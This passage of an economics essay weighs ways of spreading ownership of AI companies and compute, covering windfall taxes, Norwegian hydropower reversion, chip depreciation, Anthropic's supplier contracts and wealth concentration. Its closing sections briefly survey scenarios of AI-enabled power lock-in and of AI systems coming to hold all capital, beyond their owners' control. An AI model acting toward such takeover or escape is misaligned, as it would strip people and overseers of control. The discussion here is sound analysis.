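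The rescue would also make a later takeover more expensive, because the state would be dealing with shareholders who had just invested £3.5 billion instead of lenders who already expect a loss. The decision may not come quickly, since a separate deal would give Thames until March 2028 to repay debts now due in 2027 (Wraight, 2026, *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors holding over £12bn of secured debt*). A court is to consider that extension on 13 January.

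### Taxing the gains from a cheap sale

A government can also try to recover the money from a bad sale while leaving the owners in place. Labour did this in July 1997, two months after winning an election, with a one-off windfall tax on privatized utilities. Under the *Finance (No. 2) Act 1997*, each company paid

tax = 23% × (9 × average yearly profit − value at the sale).

Schedule 1 of the Act averages the company's annual profits over its first four full financial years after listing, or over a shorter period if it had been sold recently. The formula multiplies that average by nine to estimate what a buyer might reasonably have paid for those profits. If the government sold a company for £1 billion and it then earned an average of £200 million a year, the formula valued it at £1.8 billion. The windfall was therefore £800 million, and the tax, at 23%, was £184 million.

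The windfall tax raised about £5.2 billion from more than 30 companies (Bond, Klemm and Simpson 2001, *Labour and Business Taxes*). The Treasury had expected £1.65 billion from water and sewerage companies (Hansard, *HC Deb 11 November 1997 vol 300 c505W*) and £2.1 billion from electricity (Oil & Gas Journal, *UK utilities hit by 'windfall' taxation plan*). The tax rate was 23%, which implies a total windfall of about £22.6 billion, more than three quarters of which stayed in private hands.

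Because the formula used past profits, no company could reduce its bill by investing less or moving its headquarters. Chennells concludes in *The windfall tax* that such a tax should do little economic harm if companies believe it won't be repeated. In 2001, Bond and colleagues reported that the government had resisted calls for similar taxes on banks and North Sea oil. That restraint ended by 2022, when a Conservative government imposed a special levy on oil and gas profits.

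The tax was much worse at reaching the people who had gained. An investor who bought water shares for £78 in 1989 and sold them a week later for £100 made £22 and owed nothing in 1997. The cost fell on whoever held the shares when the market learned the tax was coming, and many of them had paid full price. This is the transitional gains trap again, although a one-off tax limits how much later owners lose.

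Later assessments have been mostly unfavourable. Economics Observatory's *Levies on energy profits* cites research that found no abnormal returns for the tax to recover, and other work on its effects on investors' confidence and jobs. The first finding would undermine the case for the tax, but it is hard to reconcile with the water companies' pre-tax profits, which rose by 147% between 1990/91 and 1997/98, according to *UK Water privatisation*.

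The British formula would fit AI companies badly. Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion, so if it were valued at nine times its average annual profits, it would owe nothing unless those profits exceeded about $167 billion. The tax was designed for companies sold too cheaply, but Anthropic's buyers paid a price that already assumed enormous profits. The public had also never owned the company, so a government would need a justification other than recovering a discount. As in Britain, though, an ordinary law can take back part of a gain within months without settling who should own the company. It would not change who receives the profits in later years or who votes the shares.

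### Norwegian waterfalls on a 60-year limit

Norway decided early in the twentieth century that private investors could build hydropower plants but not keep them for ever. Its rivers belonged to private landowners, the country had little capital, and foreign companies were buying waterfalls quickly. In 1906 parliament required foreign investors and all limited companies to apply for a concession. In 1909 it added reversion, the return of the asset to the state when the concession ends.

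The EFTA Court's *Judgment of the Court* (2007) describes how reversion worked under Norway's Industrial Licensing Act of 1917. A private company could hold a large waterfall for up to 60 years, after which the state took the waterfall, dams, power station, machinery and workers' housing without payment. A company that bought a plant partway through was bound by the original end date. If it bought in the fiftieth year of a 60-year licence, it paid for only ten years of electricity, so it had little reason to complain when the state took the plant. Reversion avoids the transitional gains trap because the price reflected the end date from the start.

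Owners challenged the rule as a seizure without compensation. In 1918 Norway's Supreme Court upheld it by four votes to three, according to the encyclopedia article *1918 Waterfall Case (Norway)*. The narrow margin suggests that imposing reversion on plants already built with permanent rights might well have failed.

By 2004 only about ten plants had reverted to the state in the ordinary way. The state sold most of them to public companies, but sold one back to its former private owner and leased three back to theirs. Public bodies owned about 88% of Norway's capacity by then, but reversion applied to only about 7%, so most public ownership must have come from other sources, such as plants that the state and municipalities built or bought. Norway's lawyers argued that reversion had a larger, indirect effect because it discouraged municipalities from selling plants to private companies. A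 private buyer's ownership would have an end date, which lowered the price a municipality could get.

### Why Norway had to choose

The EFTA Court applies European single-market rules to Norway, which isn't in the European Union. It ruled in June 2007 that the 1917 law broke those rules by giving private and foreign companies concessions that expired while giving Norwegian public companies permanent ones.

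The court accepted that a country may put all its hydropower under public ownership, but Norway had not done that. Officials could decide case by case to give new concessions to private companies, sell reverted plants back to them or extend their ownership, and had done so. This discretion made the law revisable, but the court saw it as a means of controlling the industry rather than a system of public ownership. It found the law illegal for that reason and because Norway hadn't shown that it needed to treat private owners worse to protect the environment or the energy supply.

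Norway could have kept that freedom by applying reversion to public and private owners alike. Its government had proposed extending reversion to publicly owned plants in 2002, but the proposal met fierce opposition and a later government dropped it. About six weeks after the ruling, the Ministry of Petroleum and Energy's *The right of reversion* (2007) announced that private companies would receive no more concessions, though they could own up to a third of a public power company. Parliament made this permanent in 2008.

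Norway still grants hydropower licences only to public bodies, or to companies in which public bodies hold at least two thirds of the capital and the votes, according to Energifakta Norge's *The legal framework*. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2025* puts public ownership of production capacity at about 90%.

Under the new law, the remaining private owners can keep a plant until its concession ends and then lose it, or sell it earlier to a public buyer, who receives it without an end date. Norsk Hydro, an aluminium producer, used this rule for its Røldal-Suldal plants, which were due to revert to the state at the end of 2022. In October 2020 it agreed to transfer them to a new company, Lyse Kraft, in return for 25.6% of that company (KeyFacts Energy's *Hydro and Lyse to establish hydropower company* (2020)). Lyse, a group owned by municipalities, owns the rest.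 The Ministry of Petroleum and Energy (2021) then recommended removing the time limit and the reversion clause because the new owner met the public ownership rule.

Hydro thus exchanged plants it would have lost in about two years for a permanent minority stake in a larger company. Control passed to a public owner, as the law intended, but the national government gave up assets it would soon have received for free. An end date in a concession evidently doesn't prevent the parties from making a new deal shortly before that date.

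### Whether owners stop investing near the end

The main objection to concessions is that owners invest less as the end of the concession approaches. Suppose a new turbine costs 100 and brings in 15 a year. It pays for itself in about seven years, so an owner with 20 years left would buy it, but an owner with five years left would not, because they would recover only 75.

The evidence supports the claim that companies have an incentive to invest less as a concession nears its end, but it doesn't measure how much investment Norway lost. In the EFTA case, Norway didn't dispute that a time limit reduces the value of an investment, and reduces it more as the end approaches. According to the EFTA Surveillance Authority (2010), which enforces the single-market rules, Norwegian legislators introduced "early reversion" in 1969 to avoid a fall in investment late in a concession. Britain's National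 Audit Office raised a similar concern in 2020 about private companies that build and maintain schools and hospitals under long contracts, because they can increase their returns by spending less on maintenance in the last years.

Early reversion let the Norwegian state take over a hydropower plant with less than 25 years left on its concession. From 1993, the state could then sell the plant back to the same company at market value for another 50 years. This gave the company a reason to invest and the state money early, but it also postponed the public takeover for that long. In all five cases under the 1993 rules, the plants went back to their previous owners. Parliament abolished early reversion in 2008 because it was inconsistent with public ownership.

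Other terms protect investment without extending the concession. The state can promise to pay for the remaining useful life of an improvement. If the turbine lasts 20 years and the owner installs it five years before the concession ends, the owner would receive three quarters of the cost, or 75, at the handover. The owner might then spend too much, so the state has to approve each project in advance. A contract can also require an inspection some years before the end and let the state hold back money until the owner has made repairs.

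British rail has allowed the remaining cost of an upgrade to pass to the next operator. When Chiltern Railways upgraded its main line and opened a new route to Oxford, Network Rail paid for much of the work and recovered the money through a yearly charge on whoever ran the trains. Chiltern therefore didn't have to earn back the whole cost before its contract ended.

Norway's current rule also helps, probably more than its drafters intended. If a private owner can sell to a public buyer that isn't bound by the end date, the owner will get something back for a new turbine, because the buyer can use it for its full life. But the public then pays for a plant it could have had for nothing by waiting.

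Permanent owners can also underinvest. Thames Water had no end date to discourage investment, yet it still ran out of money for its pipes. To judge a concession fairly, low investment in its last years should be compared with what the same owner would invest under a permanent right. That amount depends on debt and regulation as well as on how long the owner's rights last.

### How far this applies to AI

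Companies that wanted Norwegian hydropower had to accept Norwegian terms because waterfalls can't be moved, and a British train operator can't take its line abroad either. But AI developers can train models in many countries, and the Institute for Government warns that even a windfall tax may lead international companies to take their business elsewhere. Much of an AI developer's value also lies in its staff, who could resign before a handover. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign in 2023.

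Reversion is also harder to apply to AI chips, because they lose most of their value within several years. A hydropower plant can still run for decades after a 60-year concession ends, so the state receives a valuable asset. If a concession were short enough to return useful chips, perhaps three or four years, the owner would always be so close to expiry that new investment would hardly pay off. Land, buildings and power connections last longer, so they suit reversion much better than chips do.

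A government also loses more by waiting for a concession to expire when the industry is changing quickly. Britain lost little by letting its train contracts run for up to three more years. Anthropic's value rose by more than half in the six months before its listing, and a 25-year concession on a comparable asset might expire only after its holders had collected most of the profits.

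## Who owns the chips, data centres and power

The layers of compute last for very different lengths of time. Developers use a chip in their largest training runs for about four years. The site, the building and the grid connection can last for decades. Developers rent capacity on fixed-term contracts, mostly of three to ten years. Depending on the layer, a company that owns much of it today might still own it in ten years, or might be left with machines that few people want.

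### Five companies own most AI compute

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI measures compute in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, so more powerful chips count for more. Its *Who owns the world’s compute?* puts Google first, with about 25% of all compute sold since 2022. About three quarters of Google's compute comes from TPUs, chips it designs itself, while the other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia.

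OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list because they rent nearly all the compute they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a rented chip to the cloud company that supplies it. Among the large independent developers, only xAI owned most of its compute, and SpaceX has since absorbed the company. Epoch AI defines ownership informally. Some chips it assigns to a technology company belong partly to outside investors or serve as collateral for loans, so the figures are a better guide to who controls compute day to day than to who would keep it in a bankruptcy.

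### How quickly chips lose their value

Epoch AI measured how long after a chip design's release developers kept using it for frontier training, meaning to train one of the ten largest models at the time of publication. For the five designs it studied from Nvidia's V100 onwards, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years.

The chips themselves last much longer. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites a research cluster that physically replaced fewer than 1% of its cards a year, and notes that cloud companies have retired old models that still worked after seven to nine years. But the rent a chip earns falls over time. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, and the same chip now earns between $1.02 and $1.58. Running it costs about $0.40 an hour, so its owner still has a good reason to keep it switched on.

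Resale prices have fallen even further. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), which describes running AI models on second-hand chips, found that by March 2026 an A100 had lost 84.2% of its value and a V100 had lost 99.4%, leaving it worth $60.

According to theCUBE Research, Amazon, Google and Microsoft now spread the cost of their cloud servers over six years in their accounts, up from three or four. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues that the chips' real economic life is far shorter, because a three-year-old chip can't compete with much faster new ones. A companion CITP post, *AI Chip Lifespans*, adds that weak rental prices show little demand for old chips. Rents have since moved both ways. Zeoli reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers,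 Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus.

Zeoli's evidence that old chips remain useful is stronger than the evidence that they don't. But an owner's influence depends on their share of all compute, which shrinks as others add newer chips, even if the owner's old chips still work.

Chips also earn much of their money early. By Zeoli's figures, an H100 bought for $40,000 in late 2023 would earn about $101,000 after running costs over six years, half of it in the first two. A government that took over the chip in its fourth year would have missed about two thirds of the earnings.

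### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

Anthropic's filings show how a developer can depend on compute it doesn't own. The company's contractual commitments total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, according to Zinner. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its November share sales, enough for about 20 months of payments at that rate, not counting revenue.

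The terms for leaving vary widely. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives most of the terms in the table. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the later and slightly higher minimum for Google.

| Supplier | Commitment | Ends | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
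| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | As above, or for any capacity Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic owes the first three minimums, $276.2 billion in all, whether or not it uses the capacity. It pays only as the suppliers deliver, which protects its cash if chips arrive late, but the delay would still set back its plans.

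The SpaceXAI contracts are much easier to end, but SpaceXAI can end them too. Once SpaceXAI has delivered all the contracted capacity, Anthropic will be paying about $3.1 billion a month for compute that a competitor could withdraw with three months' notice. Revisable terms favour the side with the better alternative, which may not be a developer short of compute.

Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence. Its software can move work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It has also started a programme, Anthropic Direct, which Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes as essentially setting up its own data centres. That description overstates Anthropic's ownership, because partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the compute. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, before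 interest.

### How Broadcom finances the rent

Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, about a third of that rent. According to Rijo's account of the contract, each loan replaces a quarterly payment that Anthropic owes Broadcom for equipment, so Anthropic never receives the money. Broadcom charges 9% interest a year, or 13% on loans issued while Anthropic is in breach, and adds it to the debt every quarter. After five years, Anthropic would owe about $1.56 billion on a $1 billion loan at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher.

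The loans can also convert into Anthropic shares, which could dilute other shareholders' stakes to pay for chips that have already lost most of their value.

Anthropic has warned that certain defaults could make a large part of the rent due at once and limit its use of the Broadcom loans to pay it, according to *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

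Outside investors own other chips that Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one deal for more than a gigawatt (GW) of TPU systems. A company created for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys the systems, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the rent. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. Broadcom then covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

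Broadcom's promise makes borrowing cheaper. Lenders accepted 5.75% on the largest supported part of the debt but wanted 8.5% on the unsupported part, which also ranks behind the rest for repayment. On $24 billion, that difference comes to $660 million a year. In October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced a second vehicle, for $63 billion (Broadcom, *Landmark $63 Billion Financing*, 2026). Broadcom again guarantees part of the equipment's later value.

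### Suppliers that own shares but have no ordinary votes

Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic and Google's 13.4% stake are in Class N shares, so their influence comes from contracts. Google has yet to provide $10 billion of the financing it promised, but it can defer money tied to revenue targets. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of compute capacity.

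The contracts also cap how much of Anthropic each supplier may own, at 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google. Zinner notes that each supplier can waive its own cap. Amazon's cap therefore doesn't protect Anthropic from Amazon. Amazon's 14.6% stake is already above 12%, so either it waived the cap or the contract counts shares differently.

Anthropic told investors that its cloud suppliers are also competitors and could put their own computing needs first and learn about its plans from its orders. The suppliers' shareholdings in Anthropic reduce this risk. Amazon would lose heavily if Anthropic failed, since it valued its position in the company at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with it (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Adding it Up*).

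Smaller conflicts are still possible. Suppose Amazon delays a chip delivery to train its own models, and the delay lowers Anthropic's value by $10 billion. Amazon's stake would lose about $1.5 billion. Amazon would still gain from the delay if it earned more from using the chips elsewhere than it lost on its stake and in contract penalties. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier has used its rights to pressure Anthropic, but the companies have made only parts of the contracts public.

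The payments constrain Anthropic even if every supplier behaves well. If the directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust withheld a model for six months on safety grounds, about $35 billion would still fall due in that time at the current rate, and missed revenue targets could delay Google's financing. The directors have the legal power to wait, but waiting would be expensive whether or not any supplier had a vote.

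### Sites and power last longer

Anthropic's five planned data centres with the cloud company Fluidstack show the difference between owning chips and owning sites. The chip lease described above lasts five years. At Lake Mariner in New York State, Fluidstack has rented the buildings for ten years, with options for two five-year extensions. If it uses both, the site could hold about four generations of chips, and its owner, TeraWulf, would keep it afterwards.

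TeraWulf started out mining bitcoin, as did Cipher and Hut 8, the developers of two of the other sites. Mining machines become obsolete even faster than AI chips. But the companies' ownership of large power connections outlasted both the machines and the original business, and AI developers later needed those connections badly. Epoch AI explains that empty land is no substitute for such a site, because the connection, permits and electrical equipment all take time to obtain.

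Google also has a potential claim on these sites. It promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying, and received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares in return. At Lake Mariner, it may also take over the lease if Fluidstack stops paying. Google already supplies Anthropic and competes with it, and could then control the space as well.

### Public and state-backed compute

Public programmes are small by comparison. Since January 2024, the National Science Foundation has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to computing power, data and models. A federal task force had proposed $2.6 billion over six years, but the pilot relies on existing government machines and company donations, such as $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft. Researchers get time on the machines, but the public gains no lasting right to what the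 companies donate.

A law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that California has not yet built. A group of experts is to propose a design by 1 January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature provides money.

Europe's plans are larger. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund to help build up to five AI gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. By June it had received 76 expressions of interest, and in January 2026 EU governments approved rules for building them. Companies would provide much of the money, so the public would own only part of the gigafactories. Five sites would hold about half a million chips. Nvidia alone shipped more than 3 million to data centres in 2023, according to *DumpsterCluster*, although the European chips would be several generations newer.

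Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud and technology companies will make $770 billion of capital investments in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. At the 2026 rate, they would spend as much as the American task force's six-year budget in about 30 hours, and as much as the European fund in about eleven days.

Gulf governments can invest on a scale closer to that of the companies. MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi investor, was one of the first shareholders in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture. In October 2025, a group including MGX, BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to pay $40 billion for Aligned Data Centers, which has more than 5 GW of operating and planned capacity. G42, a state-backed Abu Dhabi company, is building a campus in Abu Dhabi that it plans to expand to 5 GW, about three and a half times the size of Anthropic's five Fluidstack sites. Saudi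 Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which aims to have about 6 GW of capacity by 2034.

As well as company shares, these investors are buying land, buildings and power, which should keep their value longer than chips. But the investors depend on the United States for the chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security conditions. A later administration could refuse the next order. Its power to do so would come from export law, not from the US government's stake in Intel.

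### Trying to keep 10%

Suppose a public body buys 10% of the world's AI chips today and never buys another, while total capacity doubles every year. If the world starts with 100 units of capacity, the body has 10. After five years the world has 3,200 units and the body has at most 10, or 0.3%, and none if its chips last only five years.

To stay at 10%, the public body would need another 310 units of compute over the five years, 31 times its first purchase. If the price of a unit fell by 30% each year, the extra units would cost about 7.7 times what the body paid at the start. A promise of a 10% public share therefore depends on continued spending, which a legislature can cut in any annual budget.

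Suppose the body instead owns 10% of the sites by power capacity and rents them to companies that install new chips. If chips deliver 40% more compute from the same electricity each year, its sites will host about 54 units by the fifth year, or 1.7% of the total. The body would own none of those chips, but it would collect rent and could set terms whenever a lease came up for renewal.

| What the body holds at the start | Position after five years |
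|---|---|
| 10% of chips, all still working | 0.3% of world capacity |
| 10% of chips with a five-year life | Nothing |
| 10% of sites by power, with new chips from tenants | Hosts 1.7% of world capacity |
| A contract for 10% of every owner's capacity, including additions | Use of 10% of world capacity |

Of the four, only the contract keeps pace with growth, much like a clause that protects a shareholder from dilution. It's also the hardest to obtain. No public body could sign with every owner in the world, and 10% of the capacity of a company that owns a quarter of the world's compute is only 2.5% of the world's compute. The contract would have to cover rented chips, subsidiaries and any buyer of the business, or the company could expand wherever the promise didn't apply. It would also have to specify who pays for the electricity.

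Lenders would object as well. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the loan terms of three cloud companies, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, generally forbid them to sell the chips the loans paid for. A lender relying on all of a data centre's output would probably resist giving a tenth of it to the public for free. The public body would therefore do best to ask for its share before the owner signs the loan.

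### Whether wear and growth loosen ownership

Compute can look like the easiest part of the AI industry to redistribute because chips wear out within a few years. A government that dislikes today's owners would only have to wait, and it would not owe companies such as Google compensation for their ageing chips.

Chip obsolescence favours the companies that can afford to replace the most chips, and the ownership figures are strong evidence against relying on it to spread ownership. Companies added enormous numbers of new chips between early 2024 and the end of 2025, which gave ownership plenty of opportunity to spread, but the five largest owners increased their share by eight percentage points. They had sites with power, close relationships with chipmakers, and customers whose payments could fund the next purchase. Google also had its own chip designs.

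Newcomers can enter the market. Musk founded xAI only in 2023, and Anthropic's suppliers and partners raised nearly $50 billion of debt for a construction programme that it announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI concludes from this that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. But Anthropic's lenders wanted Google and Broadcom to back most of the debt, so Anthropic expanded by relying more on established companies. A surplus of chips like the one reported in November would give public buyers and smaller companies a better chance, though they would still need data centres with enough power to run them.

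Rapid growth gives governments the option of applying a rule only to new data centres, for example as a condition of a grid connection, and leaving existing owners alone. If capacity doubled each year and all of the growth came from new sites, the rule would cover half of the total after one year and seven eighths after three. A tax on only new shares would not cover that much of a company in three years unless the company issued a great many more shares.

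In practice the rule would take longer to have that effect, because companies would first fill exempt sites with better chips, and some would build in countries without the rule. Companies would also ask for exemptions for capacity they had already ordered. If a government granted those, Anthropic's contract with Amazon could stay outside the rule until April 2036.

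## Whether early ownership lasts longer when AI replaces labour

The cases of Britain's water companies, Norway's waterfalls and General Motors all come from economies where most income was wages. Owners needed workers, and governments could tax the workers' pay. If AI comes to do most of the work, people's incomes will depend far more on how much capital they own, even if no shares change hands.

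Suppose a group owns 80% of a country's capital and earns 20% of its wages. When wages are 60% of national income, the group receives 20% of the wages and 80% of the remaining income, or 44% of the total. When wages are 10%, it receives 74%. The last column of the table shows what a public fund would receive from a 10% stake in all capital.

| Wages as a share of national income | The group's income | The public fund's income |
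|---|---|---|
| 60% | 44% | 4% |
| 45% | 53% | 5.5% |
| 30% | 62% | 7% |
| 10% | 74% | 9% |

The fund's share of national income more than doubles even though it buys no more assets. A falling wage share therefore increases the effect of existing capital ownership on incomes, whether that ownership is public or private.

### Why wealth might keep concentrating

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future.

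They argue that capital's share of income depends on how easily capital can replace labour. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as owners accumulated capital, each extra unit earned less and wages rose. This kept capital's share of income in rich countries between about 20% and 40%. Robots that can do every job don't need workers, so owners can keep adding them without driving down the return nearly as fast, and capital's share rises towards 100%.

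Few people own the kind of capital that would benefit from automation. The richest 1% of American households hold 54% of the public shares that households own, and the poorest half hold 1%. Housing makes up about half of that poorer group's wealth, and Trammell and Patel expect it to gain little.

Differences in saving then widen the gap. Suppose two families each own $1 million of capital that earns 10% a year, and one reinvests 90% of its income while the other reinvests half. After 50 years the first has about $74 million and the second about $11.5 million. In the past, such accumulation lowered returns and raised wages, which limited the divergence, but this no longer happens under full automation.

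The rich may also earn higher returns, because many fast-growing companies sell shares only to large private investors. Privately held companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Small investors could buy Anthropic's shares only after it listed, when it was already worth about $1.5 trillion.

Inheritance would matter more too. Today, people without rich parents can save from their wages, and founders can overtake old fortunes. If AI does the work and founds the companies, neither would be possible. A family's position would then depend on how much capital it started with and whether its heirs spend it, which trusts can prevent.

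Trammell and Patel therefore favour a high, progressive tax on capital, particularly on large inheritances. Roughly half of what people leave is money they would have spent had they lived longer, so taxing it does less to discourage saving. They prefer taxing capital to taxing consumption partly because only redistributing capital spreads the power that comes with owning it.

They concede that the tax would slow growth and that owners would move their investments abroad. An investor with equal holdings in two countries can put all new investment into the one with lower taxes. That country would then have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return. With returns that high, a government that waited to see how AI turned out might find that much of the capital it wanted to tax was abroad.

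### Falling returns and who pays the tax

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share can rise a long way without approaching 100%. People keep adding machines only if a new one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. That loss can be large, because the rapid progress that lets machines replace workers also makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, it must earn 33% a year. If shortages of land or energy push returns below that level, people stop adding machines, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

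This is a good objection to a forecast of 100%, but it does little to ease concerns about distribution, because the group in the table already receives 62% of national income at a capital share of 70%.

Albrecht also doubts that taxing capital would help workers. If savers insist on 5% after tax, a 20% tax means machines must earn 6.25% before tax. Investors therefore build fewer machines, and workers with less equipment earn lower wages. A worldwide tax would not solve this, because people could still save less.

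The objection is strongest during the decades when wages still matter. It also depends on savers demanding the same return no matter how rich they become, and on what the government does with the revenue. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, points out that transfers can raise workers' incomes directly. In a very rich economy, even a small tax could pay for generous transfers.

Governments could instead tax consumption or land, both of which Albrecht mentions. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) finds that consumption taxes may become a main source of revenue once AI displaces labour. Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally, would not discourage saving in a fully automated economy. But it would leave the same people owning the capital and voting the shares. Land can't move abroad, but natural resources earn only about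 5% of world income, which limits what a tax on them could raise.

### Human services, competition and cheaper goods

Labour's share might hold up because people want some things done by a person, such as live music. Trammell takes up this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He supposes that a consumer's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machines can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as people can. But machine-made goods become plentiful, so an extra one is worth less and less, while the supply of human services stays fixed. If L is 1 and prices match what one more unit is worth to buyers, human services take 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

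Trammell nonetheless expects such preferences only to slow the fall in labour's share. The formula includes only one kind of machine-made good, but companies keep inventing new ones. Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% as other drinks multiplied, although its maker could limit the supply. Human services also take time that people might prefer to spend on something better. The soda comparison is only an analogy, and nobody has observed how people spend when machines can do everything else.

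Competition could pass much of the gain to customers. Trammell and Patel note that railways made transport cheaper, so most of the growth they made possible went to people who bought and sold goods rather than to railway owners. But cheaper goods don't give anyone a stake in the companies, and as Mowshowitz observes, someone with no wage and no capital can't buy the goods at any price.

Newer models differ on which owners would gain most. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) treats hardware and software as complements. Under full automation, AI software becomes abundant while chips and robots remain scarce, so nearly all income eventually goes to hardware owners. AI developers' share may rise sharply at first but then falls towards zero, and a tax on AI use eventually raises little revenue.

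*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) instead assumes that developers keep collecting a fee worth about an eighth of output. In a country that imports its AI, the fee goes abroad, and foreigners gradually come to own about 70% of the country's capital. The two models differ mainly in whether developers can keep charging well above cost. If they can't, a 5% public stake in OpenAI would eventually matter much less than a 5% stake in the world's compute. A fund that held both would not have to predict which outcome will occur.

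### Whether owners could block redistribution

All these economic arguments assume that governments remain able and willing to tax. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine question this in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by analogy with countries that depend on oil revenue. A ruler with oil revenue doesn't need a productive population to tax, and so has less reason to give people schools or a say in government. AI could give governments and companies everywhere that kind of income.

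Oil states show that the incentive exists, but not that governments always follow it. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) gives Norway as a counterexample, because it puts its oil profits into a sovereign wealth fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, so the pessimistic forecast assumes that AI income would overwhelm existing democratic institutions. This is a stronger claim than saying it would prevent new ones from forming.

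*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence without any coup, as AI takes over their roles in the economy, culture and government. One co-author summarised the political part in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay. States now depend on people because people do their thinking, staff their armies and police, and can revolt or vote. The co-author predicts that this dependence will weaken at about the same time as labour's share of income falls.

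Trammell and Patel suggested that ordinary people might keep some leverage through their ability to cause havoc, for example with engineered viruses. The commenter answers that such weapons threaten people far more than they threaten states run by machines, and would give rulers a reason to want fewer people at liberty. That answer is convincing because workers who threaten a virus, unlike those who threaten a strike, are also threatening to kill their neighbours.

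But the state's dependence on people may not fall along with wages. A country could automate most of its factories and offices while keeping human soldiers, judges and tax inspectors. Its owners of capital would be very rich but would still have to obey tax law. Replacing the people who enforce the law is a separate decision, and a legislature could decide against it.

William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how power might become permanent. A dominant government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control over military and police robots, and store copies of it in many places. The government could periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. Rulers could also prevent the changes that now follow a ruler's death by living indefinitely or designing successors who share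 their values.

MacAskill adds that leaders don't need all of this at the start. Leaders who are secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A similar sequence for ownership might begin with companies using their profits to win a temporary tax exemption, then using the untaxed profits to make it permanent.

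The essay shows how such a regime could work if the technology existed. It assumes that AGI arrives and speeds up technological change enormously, that its makers can reliably give it lasting goals, and that no rival overthrows the regime. MacAskill is more concerned with whose values last than with which individuals stay in power, and he doesn't argue that today's shareholders would keep their shares.

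Early owners might well lose their property if AI replaces labour. Mowshowitz asks why property rights should survive such a large change, particularly if AI systems are far more capable than their owners. He expects AI systems to end up with all capital if they can own it. The conditions that would free owners from voters and workers could therefore also free AI systems from their owners, and early ownership would then end sooner than it does now.

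### Why redistribution might become easier

Governments still have the power to tax, and voters have supported its use against owners. Britain's Labour Party imposed a windfall tax on privatized utilities in 1997 after winning an election. States can also pursue capital across borders. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Trammell and Patel credit this with ending Swiss banking secrecy.

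They think full automation should make redistribution easier while democracy lasts. A government would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than pay.

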